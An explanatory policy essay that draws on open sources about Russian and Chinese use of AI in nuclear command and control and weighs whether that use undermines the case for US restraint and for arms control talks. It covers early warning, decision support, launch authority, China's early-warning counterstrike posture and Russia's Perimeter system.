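# Does Russian and Chinese Use of AI in Nuclear Command and Control Undermine the Case for US Restraint and Arms Control Talks?

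## Nuclear command and control, where AI can enter it, and the argument in question

Nuclear command and control is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces. It includes managing the forces, planning for their use, monitoring events, making decisions, and directing the forces to carry out those decisions. Militaries increasingly look to artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly machine learning, to sort the data this work depends on and to speed up related staff work. Open sources (official papers, military journals, procurement notices, satellite images, press and think-tank reports) indicate that Russia and China are bringing AI into their nuclear, conventional and dual-use command systems. Some conclude from this that the United States has less reason to limit its own use of AI or to negotiate limits with its rivals. Others answer that restraint makes the United States safer whatever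 its rivals do, and that it may lead them to make commitments of their own. To follow the dispute, readers need to know which parts of nuclear command AI could change and who makes the decisions in each.

American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2) from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), though people often conflate them. NC2 is the authority itself, which in the United States belongs to the president. NC3 is the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people through which the president exercises that authority. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and lists five functions. Force management covers the assignment, training, maintenance and supply of the forces. Planning produces the options for using them. Situation monitoring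 collects and assesses information about forces, possible targets and world events. Decision-making covers the review and consultation before an order, and force direction carries out the order, including an order to stop.

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, cite an estimate that American nuclear command and control comprises more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, most of which also serve conventional forces. Russia's network is similarly old and sprawling. China's is simpler, with less Cold War hardware to retrofit, and China can add new technology to it more quickly.

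### One missile warning, from sensor to launch crew

American infrared satellites watch for the heat of missile launches over foreign missile fields, and ground radars can track a missile once it climbs into their view. Software compares the signals with the known marks of a launch or a ballistic trajectory. AI could do this sorting, and in a loose sense it already does. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes rule-based programs that identify a launch and pass it to human operators for validation. These programs follow instructions written by engineers, so the same input always gives the same output. A machine-learning model is instead fitted to patterns in training data. It may catch what the rules miss, but nobody can trace its output to written instructions, and there is no archive of real nuclear attacks to train it on.

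If the signal crosses a preset threshold, the system generates an alert automatically. In the American system, as Saltini and colleagues explain, this happens only when at least two independent kinds of sensor have detected the threat. The alert goes to command centers such as the National Military Command Center, where officers check it against other sources while computers calculate the trajectory, the likely point of impact and the time left. AI could combine all this information into one picture. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attack, already has a tool, Pathfinder, that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, according to Mishra and Reiner. People still judge whether the attack is real. But requiring two kinds of sensor protects against false alarms only if the two can fail separately.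 If one model cleaned and merged both data streams before an officer saw either, a single error in the model could make both sensors appear to confirm an attack.

When an alert survives these checks, duty officers hold a secure conference call with the warning centers and senior commanders, adding the president if the threat still looks real. The participants say how confident they are in the warning and discuss possible responses. People do all the deliberating, but much of the information they discuss comes from computers. Saltini and colleagues describe decision-support programs already in use at NORAD and at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the American nuclear forces, that present options and their consequences when time is short. AI could go further by proposing courses of action, simulating the enemy's reply, or reordering a target list as new intelligence arrives. The Federation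 of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a February 2025 workshop where thirty specialists and officials discussed these uses. They rated planning, targeting and decision support as riskier than maintenance or early warning, and worried in particular about software that predicts an adversary's behavior. They also raised automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over human judgment.

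Then the president decides. Advisers may argue, but American law and practice require nobody else's consent. One option is launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. A long-range missile from Russia takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast takes less, so only minutes remain after detection and assessment. The alternative is to wait and rely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. AI makes no decision at this step unless a state delegates one to it, but it can still change the time available. Supporters of using AI hope it will process warnings faster, leaving the president more time to think. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop also saw that benefit, but feared that fast analysis would instead encourage leaders to decide faster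 and so speed up the conflict.

After the president makes a choice and proves his or her identity with a code, staff turn the choice into an emergency action message, a short coded order to the forces. Software can compose an authenticated message very quickly, but only after a human decision. Very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten sites broadcast the order to submerged submarines, and Navy E-6B aircraft can relay it if an attack has destroyed the ground stations. AI could route the message around jammed or broken links, a task that Saltini and colleagues consider too fast for people, while a human would still decide what the order is.

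The last people in the chain are the crews in missile launch centers, submarines and bombers. They compare the codes in the order with codes they hold, and more than one person must act to launch a weapon. They verify that the order is authentic but are not expected to reconsider it. Software could check the codes and start the launch sequence without them, but a state that allowed this would remove the last chance for a person to notice that something is wrong.

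### Launch authority, decision support and the systems around them

As the warning sequence shows, AI can be involved in nuclear command to very different degrees. Launch authority is the power to order the use of nuclear weapons. Automating it would let a machine order or trigger a launch without a human decision. Shanahan considers this the gravest danger, but also well understood and fairly easy to prohibit. The United States has publicly pledged to keep humans in control of launch authority.

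Decision support inside NC3 is much broader. It includes software that classifies a heat signature, estimates where a missile will land or drafts a list of options. A human makes the decision in each case, and the question is how well that person can decide with what the software supplies. The workshop participants were less concerned where people have time to check an output against real data, and more concerned where the output must feed a rapid decision that nobody can check.

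Conventional and dual-use systems surround NC3. A dual-use command system is a sensor, network or headquarters that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. Shanahan's example of a system that seems remote from nuclear decisions is Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applies computer vision to military intelligence. An analyst may use such a tool for a conventional purpose, and its output may end up in an assessment that reaches the president, who may not know that AI was involved. Dual use creates a second hazard, which specialists call entanglement. An attack on a satellite that carries both nuclear and conventional traffic may be meant to blind conventional forces, but the victim may mistake it for the start of a nuclear strike. A conventional surveillance network that used AI to find submarines or mobile missile launchers would also threaten the other side's second-strike capability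 without involving any nuclear command system.

Accounts conflict on how much AI is already in NC3. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. Three months earlier, the Federation of American Scientists had reported a broad understanding among participants in its workshop that AI was already there, mainly in early warning and signal processing. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says it is clear that AI and machine learning now contribute to many such systems, but adds that analysts assume the main uses are support tasks such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring. Part of the conflict arises because the workshop counted older rule-based programs as AI. From here on, AI integration means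 machine learning or AI-based autonomy, which excludes some of those programs. The rest of the disagreement concerns secret systems, so a shared definition would not resolve it. Given these differences, the statement that a country is putting AI into NC3 conveys very little unless it names the function.

### The arms control setting

No treaty has limited American or Russian strategic forces since New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had held each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026), although inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but President Donald Trump did not take up the offer. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts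 the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads. STRATCOM's commander puts Russia's at about 4,600, while Kristensen and Korda think 4,400 more likely. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads and probably stores nearly all of them apart from their launchers. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 by 2030, which would still be only about a quarter of either larger stockpile (SIPRI, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). China cites this gap when it declines to join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" (Tandon, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, 2026). On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Trump said that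 he and Xi agreed on the value of guardrails for AI (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Daryl Kimball called the declaration useful but "woefully insufficient", and noted that the three countries had held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026).

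### The argument against restraint and talks

American officials already judge limits on warheads by how rivals behave. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has said that an arrangement that ignores China's buildup would leave the United States and its allies less safe. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, calling a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate". Neither man was talking about AI. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop came closer, with a session on whether anything China did with AI in its NC3 should change how the United States judges its own use of AI there. The version of the argument below is a reconstruction, not the words of any one advocate.

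1. Russia and China are integrating AI into their nuclear, conventional and dual-use command systems. To test this one has to look at what open sources report about each country, and then at how much such reports can prove about systems that governments keep secret.
2. The integration gives them a military advantage over a United States that holds back. Here the question is how a rival's use of AI changes what the United States gains or loses by limiting its own.
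3. The integration also shows that they will not accept limits. The most direct evidence is the way Beijing and Moscow have answered American commitments on AI and nuclear weapons.
4. So American restraint is costly. This follows from the claim of advantage, and the size of the cost depends on which functions the United States gives up.
5. And talks are futile. This follows from the claim that rivals will refuse, and it also depends on whether anyone can define a limit on AI in nuclear command and check that others observe it.

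A person may make the argument with only one of its two middle premises, but it is then a different argument. Advantage alone supports the conclusion about restraint but does not show that talks are futile. It may even count in favor of talks, since a limit on both sides would remove the rival's lead. Refusal alone supports the conclusion about talks and leaves open whether the United States would lose anything by limiting itself.

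The argument also has to stay within one layer or explain how it moves from one to another. If China uses machine learning to identify ships as targets for conventional missiles, an advocate who infers that the United States should loosen its limits on AI in nuclear decision support or launch authority has to explain the connection. Dual-use systems may provide one, because the same network can serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

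### The argument for restraint

The reply, in the same form, starts from American safety and not from anything rivals do.

1. A failure of AI in American nuclear command could contribute to a catastrophic mistake whether or not Russia and China use AI. The risks in question are the ones the missile warning brought out: a false classification, a shared error in fused data, an option that tired people accept because a machine proposed it.
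2. So keeping AI out of the most dangerous functions pays for itself, even if no rival follows. This meets the claim that restraint is costly head on, and the same comparison of American gains and losses tests both.
3. Restraint can also build momentum, because a state that has publicly limited itself makes it easier for others to accept the same limit. Earlier cases of one-sided restraint in arms control are the evidence on this, together with what has followed from American commitments on AI so far.
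4. So the United States should keep its limits and go on seeking talks. For the talks to be worth having, there must be some limit that the parties can describe and, at least in part, check.

The workshop raised another reason to talk. Its participants feared that states would assume the worst about each other's AI and act on that belief in a crisis. A state might assume, for instance, that a rival had connected its early-warning sensors directly to its launch systems. If the participants are right, a credible statement of what a country does not automate has some value even between states that will never sign a treaty. A critic can reply that software is easy to hide and that a state can make such a statement without giving anything up.

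Someone who favors restraint can accept all of the first premise about Russia and China without weakening their case, as long as restraint benefits the United States regardless of what its rivals do. But that benefit may depend on what rivals do. If an adversary's AI made American submarines easier to find, or cut the time for a decision from minutes to seconds, a limit that had been a minor disadvantage to the United States could become a major one.

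## What open sources report about China

China publishes little about how it commands its nuclear forces and even less about AI in nuclear command. Its 2017 national AI plan mentions nuclear matters only in a brief line about security at nuclear power plants. *Science of Military Strategy 2020*, published by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), covers nuclear posture and deterrence but gives few concrete details of the command structure. A November 2025 government white paper discloses more, describing efforts to build capabilities in "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response". Most of what outsiders know about the command structure still comes from secondary sources.

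Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, surveyed open sources on the subject for SIPRI, using technical, media and industry reports where official documents were lacking. She found that the United States publishes the most about AI and nuclear weapons, with China a distant second. Her survey lists Chinese weapons and sensors that reportedly use AI. How much the list matters depends on where those systems fit into the process of making a nuclear decision and transmitting it to the missiles.

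### From the Central Military Commission to the launch units

China's Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, commands the armed forces and has authority over the country's nuclear weapons. Under it, the PLA Rocket Force operates the land-based nuclear and conventional missiles. Saalman's account of the chain of command draws on *Chinese Nuclear Command, Control and Communications*, which Wood, Stone and Corbett wrote in March 2024 for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center. In a conventional campaign, the Rocket Force works within a joint command alongside the other services. Wood, Stone and Corbett judge that in a nuclear campaign, orders would most likely bypass the joint command and go straight from the commission to the launch units, so that the missiles could be launched quickly. The decision would come from the Joint Operations Command Center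 in Beijing. Theater and service headquarters have command posts underground, on vehicles and in aircraft.

A chain this short saves time. It also means that fewer officers handle an order and could notice that something is wrong with it.

China is reportedly fielding a layered network of early-warning satellites and radars, including over-the-horizon radars and others designed to detect stealthy aircraft or low-flying cruise missiles. Joint theater command posts collect and analyze the sensor data and pass it on. The nuclear launch order bypasses these posts, but they are still dual-use command systems because they handle warning data while the theater commands also run conventional operations. An AI tool that a theater headquarters acquired to track ships and aircraft could end up processing missile warnings as well, even if no one had decided to put AI into nuclear command.

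Part of the March 2024 study is out of date because China dissolved the Strategic Support Force, the core of its information warfare forces, in April 2024. According to the US Department of Defense's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and a new Information Support Force now answer directly to the commission. The Information Support Force runs the PLA's information networks and provides communications for the whole military. The commission therefore controls the networks its orders depend on more directly.

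Beijing suspended one member of the commission, Admiral Miao Hua, in November 2024 and reportedly detained a vice chairman, He Weidong, the following March. It had already fired two commanders of the Rocket Force and replaced senior officers in the force with officers from the navy and air force. The US Department of Defense believes that the removals have reduced Chinese leaders' confidence in their senior officers. The public record does not show how this affects their approach to automation. It could push them toward automation if they trust a sensor feed more than a general's summary of it. It could equally lead them to keep nuclear decisions among very few people and distrust any software that the disgraced officers had bought.

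### Early-warning counterstrike

China has long relied on second-strike capability. The US Department of Defense says China "probably made progress" in 2024 toward a faster response, which the department calls an early-warning counterstrike and likens to launch on warning.

The evidence for this shift consists of hardware and one exercise. In 2024 and early 2025, China put two more Huoyan-1 satellites, which probably carry infrared sensors, into geosynchronous orbit. It also has several large ground-based phased-array radars that can detect ballistic missiles thousands of kilometers away. It has likely loaded more than 100 silos in three fields with solid-fuel DF-31-class missiles, which need no fueling before launch. In December 2024, the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center into western China, much as it would need to do in a counterstrike.

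The satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. If the missile takes half an hour to arrive, Chinese leaders then have about 26 minutes left. The radars can corroborate the alert only later. An intercontinental warhead travels about seven kilometers a second, so a radar that first detects it 3,000 kilometers away confirms the attack about seven minutes before the warhead could pass overhead, or slightly longer before impact if the target is farther inland. Leaders who wait for radar confirmation must finish assessing the attack, decide, give the order and launch within those few minutes. Acting on the satellite alert alone would give them far more time but weaker evidence.

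The posture therefore creates a demand for fast data processing. If software can more quickly recognize a launch, calculate its trajectory or match a satellite track to a radar track, leaders have more time to decide or to wait for data from a second sensor. An analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, concludes that the move toward launch on warning gives Beijing more reason to use AI in processing data for nuclear decisions. That motive is plausible, but it is not evidence that China has installed such a system. China could also speed up processing without machine learning by using rule-based programs, as the United States does. China's younger sensor network also has fewer years of recorded rocket tests, fires and sensor faults on which to train a model.

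China's early-warning counterstrike posture is incomplete if, as Kristensen and colleagues think, the country still stores nearly all its warheads apart from the launchers. A missile in a silo cannot be launched within half an hour of a warning if its warhead is in a depot. The US Department of Defense counts missiles in silos, but that count doesn't show how many, if any, are ready to fire. Preparations to move warheads onto missiles in peacetime would be stronger evidence of the posture than another radar.

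The shift to launch on warning is in tension with Beijing's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. A launch on warning keeps that pledge only if the warning is true. If the warning were false, China would start a nuclear war believing it was answering an attack. The quality of the warning software therefore matters more than it did under the old posture, when China could wait for a detonation to confirm that an attack was real.

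### The systems that reportedly use AI

Saalman writes in her summary that China has integrated AI into a range of nuclear and nuclear-related systems, but in her introduction she refers more cautiously to systems "thought to incorporate" it. The cautious wording fits the evidence, which comes mostly from technical, media and industry reports. Few official documents connect AI with nuclear forces. The functions she lists are also broad. Missiles had precision guidance for decades before machine learning, so a claim of AI-enabled guidance may refer to a trained model that recognizes targets or to a more ordinary program labelled as AI.

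The first use on the list is guiding and maneuvering the DF-26 missile and hypersonic glide vehicles, which are launched by rocket and then glide and turn toward the target. The DF-26 is an intermediate-range missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, and Kristensen and colleagues report that China has enlarged this force again since early 2025. Glide vehicles can also carry either kind, so whether one is a nuclear weapon depends on the particular missile and warhead. In both systems, the AI would act after the decision to fire and could not cause a launch. It might still affect how China thinks about nuclear use, because a small warhead has to land close to a military target to destroy it, and better guidance therefore makes a limited nuclear strike more practical. The US Department of Defense believes that China is probably seeking warheads with yields below 10 kilotons,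 less than that of the Hiroshima bomb, and that the DF-26 and the ballistic missile carried by the H-6N bomber are precise enough to deliver them.

Warning and situational awareness are nearer to nuclear command. Saalman lists AI for these purposes, and for decision-making, in radars, early-warning platforms, the nuclear-capable H-6N bomber, and the H-20, a stealth bomber in development. The large phased-array radars probably support the early-warning counterstrike, while over-the-horizon radars detect ships and aircraft in the western Pacific and chiefly serve conventional forces. "Decision-making" in a radar may mean only that software selects which echoes to track, and in a bomber it may mean advising the crew about threats along the route. Neither involves advising the Central Military Commission on whether to retaliate. But a radar error could still reach the commission, so the radars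 and early-warning platforms are the items on the list most relevant to a nuclear decision.

The survey lists satellites under simulation and modeling, citing the Jilin-1 series and the five-satellite Taijing-4 03 constellation. Jilin-1 is a commercial imaging fleet with military uses, and neither constellation is a nuclear weapon system. The US Department of Defense counts more than 100 Jilin-1 satellites in low orbit. It also reports that the PLA is investing in and fielding automated detection and tracking from low orbit, but does not say whether the detection uses machine learning. Its figures for reconnaissance satellites are hard to reconcile. It reports more than 359 in January 2024, 67 launches during that year, and then a total of more than 500, which suggests that the two totals count different things. Either way, the number of satellites is growing, which helps the PLA find and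 target US and allied forces in the Pacific.

A Shanghai company plans a constellation of 12,000 communications satellites, and American analysts expect access to networks like this to help the PLA with communications, early warning and targeting. This would entangle conventional and nuclear functions, whatever software the satellites carry, so an American attack on such a network to protect aircraft carriers might also degrade China's nuclear warning.

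The remaining entries, on autonomy and swarming, include the BZK-005 reconnaissance drone, the GJ-11 combat drone, the JARI uncrewed surface vessel and several uncrewed underwater vehicles, all conventional. Saalman adds the CJ-10 cruise missile, which she describes as dual-capable. The underwater vehicles would matter to nuclear deterrence if they could find and follow missile submarines. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese specialists disagree about how well remote sensing works in undersea warfare, so there is no consensus in their literature that submarines can be reliably detected.

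The published evidence is most plentiful for weapons and sensors and thin for the command system. Writing for the Nautilus Institute in 2019, Kania examined early signs that the PLA was exploring, or might later choose, new technologies such as AI for warning, decision support and targeting within NC3. Seven years later, Saalman still writes about the command structure in the conditional, saying AI "would ostensibly" help the Rocket Force sort large amounts of data and pass on timely analysis. The US Department of Defense lists AI among the military technologies whose development China is accelerating, but its section on Chinese nuclear forces, which describes satellites, radars and silos in detail, does not mention AI.

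### What procurement reveals

Much of the technology on these lists comes from companies that also sell to civilians. Under a policy of military-civil fusion, China encourages commercial firms to develop products that the PLA can later adopt, and the US Department of Defense describes the commercial space sector as a main route for doing so. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee promised further reforms to strengthen the policy. Military-civil fusion gives the PLA more AI to draw on, but the availability of a product is poor evidence of nuclear use, because an imaging firm's software may serve crop surveys, naval targeting or both.

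The American report offers unusually concrete evidence that the equipment a military buys may not work. Corruption investigations spread in 2024 from rocket and missile procurement to most of the defense industry, including nuclear firms and shipbuilders. At least 26 current and former senior managers at state-owned arms suppliers had come under investigation. The report links corruption to defective equipment, including missile silos whose lids malfunctioned. In March 2024 He Weidong, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, complained publicly of low-quality equipment and of false reports to the commission.

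None of the cases it details involves AI software, but they are still relevant to AI. A silo with a faulty lid cannot take part in an early-warning counterstrike, however quickly a model processes the alert. False reports are a bigger problem for machine learning than for an experienced officer, who may suspect that a unit is exaggerating its readiness. A planning tool that treats the reports as data would base its options on the exaggeration. An inventory of Chinese purchases may therefore overstate what the PLA can do and understate the danger of what it has installed.

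### The Chinese debate over AI and deterrence

Chinese scholars have debated these dangers for years, and some expect AI to make nuclear deterrence more stable. Saalman describes a 2018 report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng for the Centre for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University. They argue that nuclear rivals distrust each other and have to guess at each other's intentions, and that more efficient reconnaissance would reduce this guesswork by giving leaders more credible information. Where AI does threaten stability, they think technical remedies exist, such as silos that can better withstand a first strike. They also think AI could help verify disarmament.

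Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University made a similar case in 2022. Zhang argued that AI could strengthen arms control agreements by making reviews of nuclear arsenals more efficient, and could reduce the chance of a misjudgment by making warning more reliable. Zhang also counted better performance in NC3 and in autonomous nuclear delivery platforms as benefits, though many other specialists would consider the use of AI in such platforms a risk.

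But Chen and Zhu's report also makes a detailed opposing argument about the same reconnaissance. China hides part of its nuclear force by moving missiles around on road vehicles. AI could help the United States find and track those vehicles by sifting through sensor data. They argue that AI could weaken deterrence without finding every vehicle, because deterrence depends on an attacker's fear of retaliation and AI would only need to make that retaliation less credible.

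A state that fears for its missiles comes under pressure to fire first, or it builds more dangerous weapons to make up for lost deterrence. A rival responds, and the race may lead both to deploy AI that they know to be unsafe. The defender can also attack the enemy's sensors, deceive them with decoys, or use adversarial networks, a machine-learning technique that can generate false data to mislead another model. Chen and Zhu accept that these measures would help to hide the force, but add that the measures would also make each side's picture of the other less reliable and raise the risk of accidental escalation. Leaders could eventually have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

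The hopeful and fearful arguments can both be right. Better Chinese warning could calm Beijing by showing that no attack is on the way, while better American tracking of mobile launchers would alarm Beijing even if Washington had no intention of acting on it. On this logic, China's interest in early-warning counterstrike may be partly a response to American AI. If road-mobile missiles become easier to find, firing them before they are hit looks like a way to save the deterrent. This is an inference from the scholars' reasoning, and no Chinese official has publicly given it as the reason for the new posture.

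Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyberspace governance, wrote in 2025 that a lack of transparency in AI-enabled facilities such as nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and lead people to doubt the systems in an emergency. Officers who distrust a system may ignore a true alarm or lose minutes arguing about it, which is the opposite of automation bias. The Jamestown Foundation describes an April 2025 article in which Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies set out several ways AI in NC3 could raise the risk of escalation. It adds that the wider Chinese discussion covers the weaknesses of AI that processes early-warning data and AI that generates options for leaders.

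These writings show that Chinese specialists understand the hazards, but they are weaker evidence of what the PLA is building. As Saalman points out, Chinese work draws heavily on Western publications, and American systems feature prominently in papers from military and defense-industry institutes as well as universities. A Chinese article about AI in nuclear warning may therefore describe American programs. Chinese researchers can still use such articles to try to copy or defeat a capability, but an outside reader cannot tell from the article alone which they have done.

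### Launch authority and the gaps in the record

None of these sources reports that China has given a machine the power to launch nuclear weapons. Those that describe the launch decision say that people make it. According to Wood, Stone and Corbett, the decision belongs to the Central Military Commission. The US Department of Defense describes an early-warning counterstrike in which sensors supply information to "a command authority", which can then order the launch. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though China has not made clear what it means by human control. The underground and airborne backup command posts also suggest that the PLA plans to keep commanders alive and in contact with the missiles, which would matter less if it expected software to retaliate in their place.

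Open sources report much less about decision support. They do not establish whether a machine-learning model filters missile alerts before an officer sees them, whether satellite and radar data pass through the same model, or whether software drafts the options that the commission would consider. They also do not report how long Chinese officers would have to check an alert under the new posture, or what they would do if satellites indicated an attack that radars had not yet confirmed.

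## What open sources report about Russia

Reports on China describe people making the launch decision. Reports on Russia are less consistent because they differ on Perimeter, a Soviet-built system better known in the West as Dead Hand. In the better-documented account, a crew in a bunker makes the final decision. The Moscow Times (2020) repeated the usual description, in which Perimeter would launch intercontinental missiles automatically. If that were right, Russia would have given up human control of a nuclear launch decades ago.

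### How Perimeter reportedly works

Much of the public account of Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces and General Staff, who spoke to *Wired* magazine in 2009. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which retells the *Wired* story, Perimeter entered service in 1985, when Soviet leaders believed that President Ronald Reagan was willing to start a nuclear war.

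According to Yarynich, Perimeter stays inactive until a senior official switches it on in a crisis. Ground sensors then monitor the country for nuclear explosions. If they detect any, the system tests the communication links to the General Staff. If the links work, someone with authority is presumed to be alive, and the system does nothing more. If the links have failed, the authority to launch passes to the duty crew in a deep bunker, who would normally be far too junior to hold it. If they decide to retaliate, they launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

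Descriptions of Russia's retaliatory system as an automatic machine and as one operated by a crew in a bunker can both be traced to the same magazine article. *Or, How I Learned To Stop Worrying* (Braverman, 2009) quotes a passage in which sensors detect an attack and a counterattack follows, with no mention of who launches it. Anyone who read only that passage would think Russia had a doomsday machine. *Doomsday Now* (2009), which also retells the article, says that launch authority passes to the people inside Kosvinsky, a mountain in the Urals.

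Specialists on the Soviet program, including the physicist Pavel Podvig, describe Perimeter as a network that relays a launch order but still needs people to give it. They say Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but did not adopt it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) cite a reference work that Podvig edited and judge it very likely that Perimeter combines sensor data by computer to help send launch orders. Their judgment concerns sending an order, and they add that questions remain about how the system functions.

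Recent evidence is firmest for the command rockets. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that a missile regiment at Yurya operates the Sirena-M, a version of Russia's Yars intercontinental missile that carries no nuclear warhead. Analysts believe it serves as a backup transmitter of launch codes, and it recently replaced an older model, so Russia is still paying for this method of reaching its missiles. Outsiders don't know whether it is also still paying for the sensors and the bunker. The blog post *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates a report by the Russian agency Interfax-AVN that Perimeter had been modernized, and in November 2020 Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control "no matter how modern and advanced" it already was. Neither statement gives technical details.

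Yarynich also gave a reason for building Perimeter. Soviet commanders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could respond, which put pressure on them to launch at the first radar alarm, even one set off by geese or meteors. If Perimeter made retaliation certain, they could wait, which would have relieved some of the pressure to launch on warning. This is a former insider's explanation, and it holds only if the leaders trusted the system when an alarm came. But it shows that automation in nuclear command can be meant to slow a decision down.

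None of this requires machine learning. Engineers fixed Perimeter's conditions in advance, and the equipment checks whether they are met. McDonnell and colleagues call it "classic AI" because they define AI very broadly, as any computer performing tasks that people associate with intelligence. That definition also covers American air defense computers of the 1950s. A fixed rule can still be dangerous, since a faulty sensor or a severed cable could satisfy its conditions. Perimeter is therefore good evidence that Moscow will automate steps around a launch, but it provides no evidence that Moscow has used machine learning for those steps.

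### What the Strategic Rocket Forces automate

The Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based intercontinental missiles, automated much of their command work long ago. In a report for the American research organization CNA, written under a State Department contract, McDonnell and colleagues take their most detailed example from a book Yarynich published in 2003. The Signal-A system, already deployed when Yarynich described it, stores several flight plans at each launcher. The General Staff or the Rocket Forces' main staff sends a launch order containing the number of a plan, the equipment selects the flight path within 10 to 15 seconds, and the missile launches. People choose the plan and order the launch. The equipment only looks up the plan by its number, so it isn't AI.

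The evidence on newer technology consists largely of writing about what AI might do. McDonnell and colleagues rate how confident they are in each reported use and how far the country has progressed with it. They conclude that the Rocket Forces are "almost certainly" exploring AI for decision support and for control systems on board weapons. "Exploring" here means serious consideration without concrete steps, so they are nearly certain only of a modest claim. They base it on an undated entry in the Russian Defense Ministry's online dictionary.

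Russian military journals go into more detail. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) surveys their articles on nuclear force management, warning and command. One article presents a model for calculating how much weight to give different signs of a fault, for later use on various kinds of Rocket Forces equipment. The model would help technicians decide what to repair and has no role in ordering a launch. Senior officers write in broader terms. The NATO Defense College quotes Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitskiy, the head of the General Staff Academy, who wants self-learning AI for everything from intelligence and weapons management to "strategic forecasting and decision-making". He was setting a direction for the armed forces as a whole, and his statement doesn't show that any missile regiment has a working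 system.

The sources come closest to describing AI in use when they discuss base security. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) draws on Russian experts who report that AI is currently used in video surveillance, in guarding fixed and mobile objects, and in protecting patrol routes, which matters for missiles that travel by road. Kristensen and colleagues report that each silo complex is receiving a perimeter defense system called Dym-2, with automated grenade launchers and remote-controlled machine guns. A person operates the remote-controlled guns, and the account does not establish whether any part of Dym-2 learns from data. A mistake in base security could kill a guard or a trespasser, but it could start a nuclear war only through a long chain of further errors, for instance if commanders mistook a false intrusion alarm for sabotage ahead of an attack.

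### Decision support in the Moscow command center

The strongest claims about decision support concern the National Defense Management Center in Moscow, which took over running the armed forces in December 2014. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin 2019) lists three control centers within it: one for strategic nuclear forces, one for combat and one for day-to-day activity. This makes the headquarters a dual-use command system and an obvious place where software used for conventional operations could be extended to nuclear ones.

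McDonnell and colleagues judge that Russia has "almost certainly" implemented AI-enabled modeling at the center to compare the strength of opposing forces, test courses of action and give commanders a common picture of events. Despite that confidence, five entries in their table of AI uses cite the same January 2020 Russian news article, backed by an earlier CNA study. They also think the center very likely uses machine learning to translate foreign-language material, based on a January 2015 press release by Rostec, the state arms conglomerate, about a system the center was going to receive. In an endnote, they write that they have no evidence of AI-enabled systems in the part of the center that controls nuclear forces.

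That endnote matters more than the ratings. On this evidence, Russia has probably fielded some kind of analytical software in a building that also houses nuclear command, but outsiders do not know whether the nuclear staff use it. McDonnell and colleagues suspect that many Russian decision-support systems are fairly simple, closer to rule-based programs than to trained models. Saltini's experts report that Russia currently uses AI for routine activity and combat management. They describe its use in planning nuclear retaliation as a possible benefit, so that function counts only as discussed. Saltini surveys five nuclear powers, and Russia is the only one for which she lists no official source on any function.

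### Early warning

In February 2021, the state news agency TASS reported a planned upgrade to the radars of Russia's missile attack warning system. McDonnell and colleagues interpret the upgrade as including AI to measure and assess incoming objects. They rate Russia as very likely pursuing this use, the rating just below having already achieved it. Russian analysts in Saltini's survey consider radar processing a good use for AI because a malfunction would do comparatively little harm, although some worry that even limited uses could make a crisis less stable.

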